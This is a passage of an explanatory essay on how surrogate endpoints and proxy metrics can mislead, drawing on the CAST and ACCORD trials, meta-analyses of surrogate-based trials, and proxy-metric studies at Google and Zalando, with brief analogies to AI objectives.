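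Patients were eligible if they had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Before randomisation, doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient. A patient could continue only if a drug cut the extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had met this requirement. They were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

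The drugs had therefore met their target of suppressing the beats in every randomised patient before the comparison began. An analyst could also have given a reliable guarantee about that target, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of patients whose beats were initially suppressed was 73% to 77%. If the patients on active drugs then did badly, a failure to suppress the beats could not explain it.

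They did very badly. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early, and NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the totals after an average of 10 months. Of 755 patients on either drug, 63 had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. These are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. (Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but these totals make it about 2.4 times as high. The preliminary figure for deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests alone was 3.6 times.)

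The investigators found no difference between the groups in fainting, new heart failure, repeat heart attacks or several other non-fatal events. A trial that counted only these events would have missed the deaths, even though they look like a better measure of patients' health than extra heartbeats.

Earlier experience with the drugs had not revealed the extra deaths either. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the drug companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients on encainide or flecainide and showed no sign of this danger. The trial revealed it with about 725 patients on the drugs. Some heart attack survivors die suddenly without any drug, so extra deaths are hard to distinguish from expected ones without a comparable group.

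Pratt and Moye also point out that the placebo group had an unusually low rate of death from arrhythmia, about the same as earlier trials had found in heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. This is a problem for the original reasoning that frequent extra beats identify patients in danger. One possible explanation is that patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress are healthier than those whose beats persist. If so, selecting patients in whom the drugs met their target of suppressing extra beats also left fewer deaths for the drugs to prevent.

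### A third drug, and patients unlike those in the trial

The investigators continued with the remaining drug, moricizine, in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains how they changed the design to give the hypothesis a better chance. They enrolled patients with weaker hearts, who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias, and allowed a higher dose. They also added a placebo to the early phase, when doctors adjust the dose. In the first trial everyone had taken an active drug during that phase, so the investigators could not tell whether the first days of treatment were dangerous.

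The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that investigators stopped the trial of moricizine, which had enrolled 1,325 patients, because of excess deaths on the drug in the first 14 days. In the longer phase there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. Epstein, Hallstrom and colleagues (1993) pooled the results for all three drugs in *Mortality following ventricular arrhythmia suppression by encainide, flecainide, and moricizine* and found that 90% of patients on active drugs were alive a year after randomisation, against 95% on placebo.

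Researchers still dispute how far these results apply to other patients. An early review, *Cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (1992), warned against extending them to people whose arrhythmias have other causes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors did so anyway and have withheld flecainide from patients with many kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. About 78% of the trial's patients had enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack, only about a fifth had a normally strong heartbeat, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart. In tissue that is short of blood, this can allow a signal to circle back and trigger a dangerous rhythm, but a stable heart may be less vulnerable.

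The evidence for this view is weaker than the evidence against the drug in CAST. Karakasis and colleagues cite a comparison of patients with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation, another rhythm disorder. The three-year death rate was 9.1% on flecainide and 19.3% on a different class of antiarrhythmic drug. Doctors had chosen which drug each patient got, and a gap that large is probably partly due to their giving flecainide to healthier people. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did considerably worse on flecainide's class of drugs than on an alternative. Karakasis and colleagues say that the encouraging results should not yet change practice.

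Most patients in CAST did not notice their extra beats, so suppressing them was worthwhile only if it prevented deaths. A patient with atrial fibrillation, however, may feel ill because of the irregular rhythm, in which case restoring a normal rhythm is part of the goal and heart rhythm is a more faithful objective.

### Three causal routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996) drew causal diagrams of how a surrogate can mislead, which Fleming and Powers later adapted. A simple equation captures the main idea:

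$$\Delta T=b\,\Delta S+d$$

$\Delta T$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters, such as the risk of death. $\Delta S$ is its effect on the surrogate, $b$ is how much the outcome changes when the surrogate changes by one unit, and $d$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome by every other route. A trial that measures only the surrogate can estimate $\Delta S$, but $b$ and $d$ have to come from other evidence.

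**The surrogate is not on the causal path.** Here $b$ is zero. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass on the infection, because a high level of virus both lowers the count and infects the baby. Fleming and Powers argue that a drug given late in pregnancy to boost CD4 cells would therefore leave the baby's risk unchanged. The count still helps predict which babies are at risk.

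When a surrogate is on only one of several paths from treatment to outcome, the treatment can help, or fail to help, by a path that nobody measured. Fleming and Powers give the example of a trial of interferon in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells cannot properly kill certain microbes. The researchers had seriously considered using two laboratory measures as the main endpoints: the killing of bacteria and the production of superoxide, a chemical that white cells use against microbes. Either would have made the trial smaller and shorter, which was attractive because the patients were children.

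Interferon reduced the rate of repeated serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on either laboratory measure. Investigators relying on those measures would have concluded that an effective drug did nothing. This would have been the opposite of the error in CAST, though the surrogate was attractive for the same reason. Designers who accept only objectives that respond quickly can reject a good policy as well as adopt a bad one.

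In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one vaccine reduced cases by 85% and another by 58%, but the less effective vaccine produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the better vaccine also contained ingredients that prompted other immune responses. Both vaccines worked, so the antibody measures would not have misled anyone about whether to vaccinate, but they would have favoured the less effective vaccine.

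Even a surrogate on the main causal path may fail to predict the outcome if nobody knows how large or how early a change in it has to be. In one trial, a drug for dissolving clots after a heart attack restored good blood flow within 90 minutes in 60% of patients, against 45% for its rival. But in a second trial, with 15,000 patients, its death rate was slightly higher, at 7.43% against 7.22%. Researchers then re-examined the first trial and found that at 30 minutes the rival had restored good flow in more patients, 39% against 27%.

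**The treatment does harm by a separate route.** Here $b\,\Delta S$ may be a real benefit, but $d$ is a larger harm. Fleming and Powers put CAST in this category. The trial showed that the drugs increased deaths by about 4.8 per 100 patients, but it could not separate the two terms. If suppressing the extra beats saved one patient in 100, the drugs must have killed 5.8 in 100 by another route. If suppression saved nobody, the other route accounts for all 4.8. The totals are the same in both cases, but the implications differ for a new drug that suppresses extra beats in some other way.

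Fleming and Powers describe a case where a strong correlation did not prevent this kind of failure. Kidney failure often causes anaemia, which doctors track by haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. A trial of 1,233 patients compared standard and high doses of a drug that raises haematocrit. Across both groups, patients with a haematocrit 10 points higher had a death rate about 30% lower. The high dose did raise haematocrit, but it increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly by causing blood clots.

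Invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose the standard-dose group contains equal numbers of robust patients, with a haematocrit of 33 and a death rate of 20%, and frail patients, with a haematocrit of 27 and a death rate of 40%. The high dose raises everyone's haematocrit by 9 points and everyone's death rate by 8 percentage points. Robust patients on the high dose therefore have a haematocrit of 42 and a death rate of 28%, while frail patients have a haematocrit of 36 and a death rate of 48%. Within each dose group, patients with a higher haematocrit are less likely to die, even though the high dose, which raises haematocrit, causes 8 extra deaths per 100 patients.

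A surrogate would be safe if it captured a treatment's entire net effect, so that $d$ was zero. Fleming and Powers consider this condition very restrictive, because researchers rarely know all of a drug's effects. It also has to hold for each kind of treatment separately. Cholesterol levels had predicted the benefits of statins well, and researchers relied on them again when developing torcetrapib, a drug that works differently. Adding torcetrapib to a statin improved cholesterol further, but the investigators stopped the trial early because it also increased deaths, possibly by raising blood pressure. A surrogate's faithfulness therefore depends on the treatment, much as Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's value depends on which language model it trains.

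### A blood-sugar target that doctors could pursue by any means

HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with a higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes and die sooner. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) cite an estimate that each percentage point lower HbA1c is associated with 14% fewer deaths. Doctors can measure HbA1c every few months, but they cannot tell when a patient has avoided a heart attack.

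The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) tested whether doctors should aim for a nearly normal HbA1c. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, report that it enrolled 10,251 patients with an average age of 62 and a median HbA1c of 8.1%. All had cardiovascular disease or additional risk factors for it. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in the intensive group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the standard group, using any approved glucose-lowering drugs they thought appropriate.

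Doctors' freedom to choose treatments makes ACCORD more like an AI system with an objective than CAST was. CAST tested a few specific drugs, whereas ACCORD tested an instruction to lower HbA1c, and doctors kept adding drugs and raising doses while it stayed too high. The trial's results therefore included any side effects of those choices.

The intensive group reached a median HbA1c of 6.4% within a year, and the standard group 7.5%. If the 14% estimate had described the effect of lowering HbA1c, this gap of 1.1 points should have reduced deaths by about 15%. The standard group had 203 deaths, so the intensive group, which was almost exactly the same size, should have had about 172, but it had 257. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years,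 about two years ahead of schedule.

This is weaker statistical evidence of harm than CAST produced. The interval only just excludes no effect, and there was about one extra death for every 95 patients over the trial. But it is strong evidence against the predicted 15% reduction, which lies well outside the interval.

The trial's primary outcome slightly favoured intensive treatment. It combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes, and 352 patients in the intensive group had one of these, against 371 in the standard group. Hoogwerf (2008), in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, explains that the difference was not statistically significant and came mainly from non-fatal heart attacks, of which there were 186 in the intensive group and 235 in the standard group. Avoiding a heart attack matters a great deal, but the combined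 outcome counts a heart attack that the patient survives the same as a death. An investigator who looked only at the combined outcome would have seen a slight improvement while deaths were rising.

Hoogwerf, an ACCORD investigator, writes that most people had expected a modest benefit or, at worst, none. Two earlier studies had given some warning of harm, but both were too small to settle the matter. In one, of 153 American veterans, death rates were 28.9 per 1,000 patients a year with intensive treatment and 17.5 with conventional treatment. In the other, a 1970s trial, patients on the drug tolbutamide had cardiovascular events and deaths at about twice the rate of those on placebo.

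### Three other trials of intensive treatment

Three other large trials compared intensive with standard blood sugar control. The table's figures come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* (Khardori and Nguyen, 2012).

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | Deaths with intensive treatment | Severe hypoglycaemia, intensive and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4%, 7.5% | 22% higher | 16.2%, 5.1% |
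| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.5%, 7.3% | 7% lower, not significant | 2.7%, 1.0% |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9%, 8.4% | 6.5% higher, not significant | 21.1%, 9.9% |
| UKPDS | 3,867 | 7.0%, 7.9% | 6% lower, not significant | Varied by drug |

Hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, is the most obvious risk of treatment to lower blood sugar. It was three times as common in ACCORD's intensive group as in its standard group, so it is a plausible cause of the intensive group's higher death rate.

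ADVANCE is the most informative comparison, because its intensive group reached almost the same HbA1c as ACCORD's without any sign of extra deaths. This suggests that a level of about 6.5% is unlikely to be lethal in itself. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* (Ferreira, 2009) lists several differences between the two trials. HbA1c fell by 1.4 points in the first four months in ACCORD, but by 0.5 points in the first six months in ADVANCE. More than 90% of ACCORD's intensive group took glitazones, a class of drugs that can cause fluid retention, compared with less than 20% of patients in ADVANCE. ACCORD's intensive group also gained about 3.5 kg on average.

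Two policies can thus score the same on an objective but affect survival differently. An evaluation that recorded only HbA1c would have rated ADVANCE's gradual approach and ACCORD's aggressive one about equally.

Severe hypoglycaemia was even more common in VADT, a trial in American military veterans, than in ACCORD, but deaths did not clearly increase. VADT was too small to reliably detect a 22% increase in deaths, so its result is compatible with both ACCORD's result and no effect.

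UKPDS, a British trial, enrolled people with newly diagnosed diabetes, whereas patients in the other three trials had had it for 8 to 12 years on average. When the trial ended in 1997, deaths did not differ significantly between the intensive-treatment group and the comparison group. The gap in HbA1c between the groups disappeared within a year, but by 2007 deaths were 13% lower in the group that had received intensive treatment, a significant difference. Benefits from lower blood sugar may therefore take more than a decade to appear. ACCORD's 3.5 years of follow-up were long enough to detect an early harm but not a late benefit, so even a comparison of deaths depends on how long a trial follows its patients.

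Hoogwerf cautiously concludes that how doctors lower blood sugar may matter as much as how far they lower it. He calculates that obese patients in UKPDS had 13.5 deaths per 1,000 a year on metformin, 18.9 on intensive treatment with other drugs and 20.6 on conventional treatment. But in a smaller group of patients already taking a sulfonylurea, another blood-sugar drug, those who added metformin had 30.3 deaths per 1,000 a year, against 19.1 for those who did not. This difference was not significant.

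### Which patients died in ACCORD

The extra deaths in ACCORD have no agreed cause. Hoogwerf reports that the investigators' first analyses did not implicate any particular drug, including rosiglitazone, or hypoglycaemia immediately before death. A later study, *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes*, notes that among ACCORD patients who reported severe hypoglycaemia, annual mortality was higher in the standard group than in the intensive group. Hypoglycaemia could still have contributed to the extra deaths, because the intensive group had three times as many such patients, but it is harder to defend as a simple explanation.

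Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that each additional percentage point of average HbA1c within the intensive group was associated with a 66% higher risk of death. The intensive strategy appeared more dangerous than the standard one only among patients whose average stayed above 7%. This is evidence against a very low HbA1c itself being the danger, because the extra deaths should then have been among the patients who reached one.

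In ACCORD's intensive group, the patient's average HbA1c to date was 7% or higher at 40.5% of visits and 6% or lower at only 4.4%. Most ACCORD patients never met their target, whereas every CAST patient had met theirs before randomisation. Riddle and colleagues conclude that factors associated with a persistently high HbA1c, rather than a low HbA1c itself, probably contributed to the excess deaths in the intensive group.

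Their finding fits several explanations. When a patient's HbA1c will not fall, a doctor with a target of 6% keeps adding drugs, so these patients may have received the most treatment for the least effect. They may also have been sicker in ways the investigators did not measure, or have taken their tablets irregularly. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many characteristics but caution that they planned the analysis after the trial and that events after randomisation could have influenced the results. The haematocrit trial is another reason for caution, because there too patients with better readings died less often, even though the treatment that improved the readings did harm.

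If the explanation about added drugs is right, the harm came from pursuing the target in people who could not reach it. A hospital might then avoid much of that harm without finding a new surrogate, by keeping HbA1c as a measure and telling doctors when to stop intensifying treatment. But nobody has shown this for ACCORD, and a hospital that simply adopted the 6% target would be adopting the policy that led to the extra deaths, whatever the mechanism.

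Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues (2023) argue in *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* that comparing the original groups is misleading because many patients switched treatment during the trial. After adjusting for the switching, they estimate that continuous intensive therapy reduced the death rate by 36% (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92), which would reverse the trial's main conclusion.

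The result of the reanalysis depends on its definition of intensive therapy. It counts a patient as receiving intensive therapy at any visit where the patient is on two or more glucose-lowering drugs, and standard therapy at any visit where the patient is on one or none. By this definition, patients in the standard group departed from their assigned treatment at 66.4% of visits, against 16.7% in the intensive group. But under the trial's rules, doctors were supposed to intensify treatment in the standard group whenever HbA1c reached 8%. If a doctor followed those rules by prescribing a second drug, the reanalysis counts the patient as having switched to the other treatment.

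Shakiba and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of taking several drugs rather than one or none. This differs from the effect of aiming for 6% rather than 7% to 7.9%, so both answers could be correct. Their method also loses much of the protection of randomisation. It assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the number of drugs and the risk of death, an untestable condition that off-policy evaluation also needs. Before adjustment, patients died at more than twice the rate while on one drug or none as while on several. Taking several drugs may protect people, but people close to death may also stop taking them.

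When Shakiba and colleagues compared the groups as the trial had assigned them, adjusting only for patients' characteristics at the start, they found 17% more deaths with intensive treatment, close to the original figure. A hospital setting a target for its doctors needs that comparison. The reanalysis is more relevant to a doctor deciding whether a particular patient should take a second drug, though it is less reliable than a trial that randomised the second drug.

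### Where HbA1c is a good surrogate

ACCORD did not discredit HbA1c for every purpose. Besides causing heart attacks and strokes, diabetes damages small blood vessels, especially in the eyes and kidneys. Fleming and Powers sort trial outcomes into four levels, from direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive down to mere correlates. They place HbA1c on the second level, as a validated surrogate for the long-term risk of this small-vessel damage in type 2 diabetes. This classification applies only if there is strong evidence that a treatment's other risks are acceptable, so it requires separate evidence about $d$.

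The trials support this use. According to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*, intensive treatment reduced small-vessel disease in ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT, but none found a significant effect on its main cardiovascular outcome. Ferreira reports a 14% reduction in small-vessel disease in ADVANCE, and Khardori and Nguyen report a reduction of about 25% in UKPDS. If the intended goal were only to protect patients' eyes and kidneys, ACCORD's target would look like a success.

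HbA1c also has some value for predicting cardiovascular events. Hasebe, Yoshiji and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of antihyperglycemic therapies on cardiovascular and heart failure outcomes*, combined 35 randomised trials covering 256,524 patients to examine whether treatments that lowered HbA1c more also prevented more events. Each additional percentage point of HbA1c reduction was associated with a 14% lower risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death (confidence interval 4% to 24%). Differences in HbA1c reduction accounted for about half of the variation in results between trials. They conclude that HbA1c is a useful marker of cardiovascular benefit across many kinds of treatment.

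This is better evidence than a correlation among patients, because it compares the effects of treatments. But the trials also differed in their drugs, patients and length, and nobody randomised those differences. When Hasebe and colleagues analysed each type of treatment separately, they found no statistically significant relationship for any of them, perhaps because there were few trials of each. Their outcome also leaves out deaths from other causes and gives a non-fatal heart attack the same weight as a death. ACCORD counts as a mild success by that measure (hazard ratio 0.90), so its 22% increase in deaths barely affects their conclusion.

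Hasebe and colleagues, however, found no significant relationship between the fall in HbA1c and the risk of heart failure. SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys remove more glucose from the blood, reduced that risk by 32%, more than changes in HbA1c or body weight could explain. The drug class that includes glitazones increased it by 38%. Both classes lower HbA1c, so a designer who used it to choose between them would miss one of their most important differences.

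Judging a diabetes drug by HbA1c alone can hide the dangers of a bad drug or undervalue a good one. Fleming and Powers give the example of rosiglitazone, which regulators approved because it lowered HbA1c. Later trials linked it to more cardiovascular disease and death. SGLT2 inhibitors are a milder version of the interferon case. They lowered HbA1c reasonably well, but a trial that measured only HbA1c would have missed much of their value.

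### Why two famous trials cannot give a failure rate

CAST shows conclusively that a treatment can achieve a measured target in every patient and kill more of them than a placebo, even when the target is plausibly linked to survival. ACCORD shows with less certainty that the same can happen when skilled doctors pursue a target by whatever means they think best. Neither result depends on a model of the patients or on anyone's opinion about which objective is more faithful.

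It is less clear whether evaluability determined the choice of target. Fleming and Powers write that sensitivity usually plays a dominant role in choosing an endpoint, because a sensitive endpoint allows smaller and shorter trials. The interferon researchers considered their laboratory measures for that reason. But doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide at least partly because they believed that extra beats caused sudden death, and they might have prescribed them even if the beats had been hard to count. The trials measure the harm from following the proxy, but not how much of that harm an evaluability requirement would have caused.

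The two trials also cannot show how often proxies fail. Doctors still discuss them because the results were shocking, while a trial that confirmed what everyone expected of a surrogate would attract much less attention. Medicine would have cautionary tales like these whether 5 or 50 in every 100 surrogates were as misleading as extra heartbeats. Estimating the true rate requires a set of trials chosen without regard to their results.

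## Comparisons across many trials and metrics

To find out how often evaluable measures mislead, a researcher would need to list every case in which someone chose a measure because it was easy to evaluate, then check how each choice turned out. Nobody has done this in full, but several groups have collected the trials that certain journals published over two years, the drugs that a regulator approved over eight years, or hundreds of experiments from one company's archive. They did not pick cases for their striking results, so their work is a better guide to frequency than CAST or ACCORD.

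### How often trials rely on surrogates

According to Fleming and Powers, sensitivity usually dominates the choice of endpoint partly because it makes a positive result more likely. This preference does not always lead to a surrogate. In a trial of a painkiller for dying patients, pain relief is a more sensitive endpoint than survival and is also what the patients want from the drug.

Still, surrogates are common. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, report that 17% to 78% of trials use one as a primary outcome, depending on the disease area and how researchers define a surrogate. Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, give a figure of 49% for the pivotal trials (those the regulator mainly relied on) behind US drug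 approvals between 2002 and 2012.

Investigators often don't say why they trust the surrogate. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 trials in which 17% had a surrogate primary outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid. Fleming and Powers's classification of endpoints suggests that many investigators would struggle to defend their choice. Of the 21 commonly used indirect measures it lists, 5 are validated surrogates, 3 are reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and 13 are only correlates. But Fleming and Powers chose these examples to illustrate a warning, so the proportions may not hold for surrogates in general.

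### Larger effects on surrogates

*Treatment effect bias in randomised controlled trials using surrogate outcomes* (Ciani and Taylor, 2011) reports a preliminary comparison of 138 trials that had a surrogate primary outcome with 132 whose primary outcome mattered directly to patients. Ciani and Taylor matched the trials on patients, type of treatment, journal and year. Their table gives results for 86 of the surrogate trials and 110 of the others. The treatment was significantly better than the alternative in 57% of those 86 surrogate trials and 37% of the other 110.

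In the full paper, *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (2013), Ciani, Buyse and colleagues excluded some trials, such as those that had stopped early, which left 84 with surrogate outcomes and 101 with patient-relevant ones. They could compare effect sizes in 134 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The average odds ratio was 0.51 for surrogates and 0.76 for patient-relevant outcomes. If 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome, an odds ratio of 0.76 lowers that to 16%, and an odds ratio of 0.51 lowers it to about 11%. Effects on surrogates were larger by a ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.01).

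Some of this gap may have causes other than the use of surrogates. The surrogate trials had a median of 371 patients, against 741 for the others, and 23% of them took place at a single hospital or clinic, against 9%. Single-centre trials tend to report larger effects whatever they measure. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for this, the ratio fell to 1.28, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.72. They describe this as consistent with their main result. It does point the same way, but the interval includes 1, so it is also compatible with no difference.

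Even a well-established ratio of 1.47 would not show that surrogates are misleading. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Without the drug, 40% of patients still have high blood pressure at the end of the trial and 4% have a stroke. With it, 25% have high blood pressure and 3% have a stroke. The odds ratios are 0.50 for high blood pressure and 0.74 for stroke, so the effect on the surrogate is larger by a ratio of about 1.5. Blood pressure is still a good guide to whether this drug works. It responds more than stroke does because it is closer to the drug's action. Ciani and colleagues give this as one possible explanation of their result.

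The error comes from assuming that strokes will fall in the same proportion as high blood pressure. A health service deciding whether the drug is worth its price could easily make this mistake, and Ciani and colleagues note that about 1 in 20 official assessments of health technologies rest on surrogate evidence alone. A doctor who only needs to know whether the drug does more good than harm would not be misled by the size of the effect, but would be misled if the surrogate and the true outcome moved in opposite directions. A ratio of average effects does not show how often that happens.

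Comparing a surrogate with the final outcome within the same trial would be more informative, and Ciani and colleagues considered this. But surrogates are attractive because they are sensitive enough to use in small trials, and those trials are often too small to measure the final outcome precisely enough to check the surrogate against it.

They do say that complete failures of surrogates "remain relatively rare", but do not count them. One of their examples is gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003 because it shrank tumours. The FDA stopped its use in new patients in 2005, after two studies found no significant survival benefit. Such failures may only seem rare, because researchers can find them only by measuring the final outcome.

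Few trials of newly approved drugs have made that measurement. Wallach and colleagues looked for later trials of 88 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2005 and 2012 based on surrogates. They could match only three drugs to a suitable trial that tested the drug for the same condition and measured a patient-relevant outcome. In all three cases, the odds ratio for the surrogate had been larger than the one for the patient-relevant outcome, by between 160% and 1,180%. Three cases are too few to average, and the blood-pressure example shows why we should expect a larger effect on a surrogate.

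Wallach and colleagues' main analysis compared 43 pairs of trials, one pivotal and one from after approval, that tested the same drug on the same surrogate. In the 12 pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an infection had cleared, the effect was 50% larger in the pivotal trial (confidence interval 1% to 123%). In the 31 pairs with continuous measures, the effects did not differ on average. When they kept only pairs that also matched on dose and comparison treatment, the 50% difference fell to 21% and was no longer statistically significant.

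These results concern whether an effect on a surrogate is found again in later trials, not whether the surrogate predicts other outcomes. Regulators may be more likely to treat a trial as pivotal if its result was partly lucky. If so, a later trial will tend to find a smaller effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. It can affect any objective, including a faithful one, if a designer tries several policies and keeps the one with the best estimated score.

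### Seventy metrics at Google

Technology companies have better data on fidelity than medicine does. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. In each experiment, the company shows a changed product to a random group of users and records many metrics for them and for a comparison group. Researchers can then see whether a fast metric moved in the same direction as the goal in each experiment. But the goal is the company's, and a user might well have a different one.

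Zito and colleagues examined 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a Google recommendation system. The north star metric was the number of daily active users. For metric $m$ over $J$ experiments, they measured

$$\text{sensitivity}_m=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf 1\big(|t_{jm}|>\tau\big),\qquad \text{directionality}_m=\operatorname{corr}\big(X_{jm},\,Y_j\big)$$

Here $X_{jm}$ is the percentage change in metric $m$ early in experiment $j$, and $t_{jm}$ is that change divided by its standard error. The cutoff for statistical significance, $\tau$, is roughly 2. $Y_j$ is the change in the north star metric during the last seven days of the 30-day experiment. A metric that changed significantly in either direction in 90 of 300 experiments would have a sensitivity of 0.3.

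Zito and colleagues plotted the 70 metrics and found that the more sensitive a metric was, the less it correlated with the long-term north star. The short-term count of daily active users had the lowest sensitivity and the highest correlation. In the illustration with ten candidate objectives, the result depended on whether evaluability and fidelity rise together. They did not for these metrics, so a team that chose the most sensitive metric would have chosen one of the least faithful.

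Zito and colleagues used this pattern to build a better metric. They combined several metrics into a proxy by taking a weighted average, whose sensitivity and correlation depend on the weights. They discarded every combination that another one matched or beat on both properties. For example, a proxy with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.5 would be discarded if different weights gave 0.35 and 0.6. The remaining combinations form the Pareto front, along which increasing one property reduces the other. At the high-correlation end, most of the weight is on short-term daily active users. At the high-sensitivity end, most of it is on metrics close to the feature being changed, such as whether a user found something satisfying to watch on the homepage.

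They then tried one combination of metrics as a proxy on more than 500 experiments over the following six months. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as short-term daily active users. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy also changed significantly in 72% of experiments, against about 40% for the short-term version. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction, and in other analyses this happened in fewer than 1% of experiments. Combining metrics therefore made the objective much easier to evaluate with very few errors in direction, even though single metrics showed a trade-off between the two.

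The 1% figure can mislead because it counts an experiment as a mistake only if both metrics changed significantly, and the north star seldom does. Zito and colleagues explain their scoring with 1,000 simulated experiments. The two metrics move in opposite directions in 3 of them, or 0.3%. But an error can be detected only in the 133 experiments where the north star changes significantly, and the error rate among those is 2.3%. The proxy rises in 169 experiments, and a team that launched all of them would be relying on the proxy alone in 93, where the north star shows no clear change either way.

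In the real data, the north star did rise on average across trials where the proxy rose but the north star's own change was not significant. Google also withholds its launches from a group of users for longer to measure the launches' combined effect. This revealed that some launches slightly harmed the north star.

### Noise that the proxy and the goal share

Zito and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their measure of directionality, which is that both metrics come from the same users. If the group that received the new feature happened to contain unusually keen users, the proxy and the north star will both look better, even if the feature did nothing. This makes the two metrics correlate across experiments for reasons unrelated to the changes tested.

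Let $R_x$ be the share of the variation in the proxy's measured effects that is real rather than noise, and $R_y$ the same for the north star. If the true effects have a correlation of $\rho$ and the errors have a correlation of $\rho_e$, the correlation that a researcher observes is

$$\rho\sqrt{R_xR_y}+\rho_e\sqrt{(1-R_x)(1-R_y)}$$

The errors can be strongly correlated. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, also from Google, reports that many proxies had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome. The north star can also be very noisy. *The Noise Is the Signal* estimates $R_y$ at 0.104 for the online retailer Zalando.

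Suppose that $\rho_e=0.6$ and $R_y=0.1$, and that the true effects on two proxies each have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects on the north star. If the first proxy is insensitive ($R_x=0.1$) and the second is sensitive ($R_x=0.9$), their observed correlations are 0.59 and 0.33. Without shared noise, they would be 0.05 and 0.15. Shared noise can therefore make an insensitive metric appear to track the north star better than a sensitive one when both track it equally well. This could explain some of the inverse relation at Google. The correlation would be inflated most for short-term daily active users, since the errors in that metric should be closely related to the errors in the same count three weeks later.

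Other work suggests that the trade-off is not purely an artefact. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* estimates the noise in each of 307 experiments and separates it from the variation in true effects. After this correction, two of its three metrics still show the trade-off, with one more precise and the other more closely aligned with the long-term outcome. The third is worse than a mixture of the other two. Three hand-picked metrics from the same company are weaker evidence than 70, but they do not have the same flaw.

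The effect of shared noise on estimated relations between metrics varied across Netflix experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that shared noise exaggerated the correlation between a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons, especially in smaller samples. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) used a different group of tests and estimated the relation between two metrics on separate halves of the users, which removes shared noise. The estimate was almost the same as without the split.

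Removing the noise can also make the choice of proxy worse. *The Noise Is the Signal* compares 69 candidate proxies across 262 Zalando experiments, again using separate halves of the customers. Proxies that shared more noise with the north star also tended to agree with it more after the noise was removed (rank correlation 0.65). This makes sense if the customers who score highly on a good proxy also score highly on the north star.

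In the paper's example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and proxy B has 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed figures are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. A researcher would therefore need 16 times as many experiments to order the two correctly as reliably as before. In a simulation based on the Zalando archive, the uncorrected method ordered pairs of proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction.

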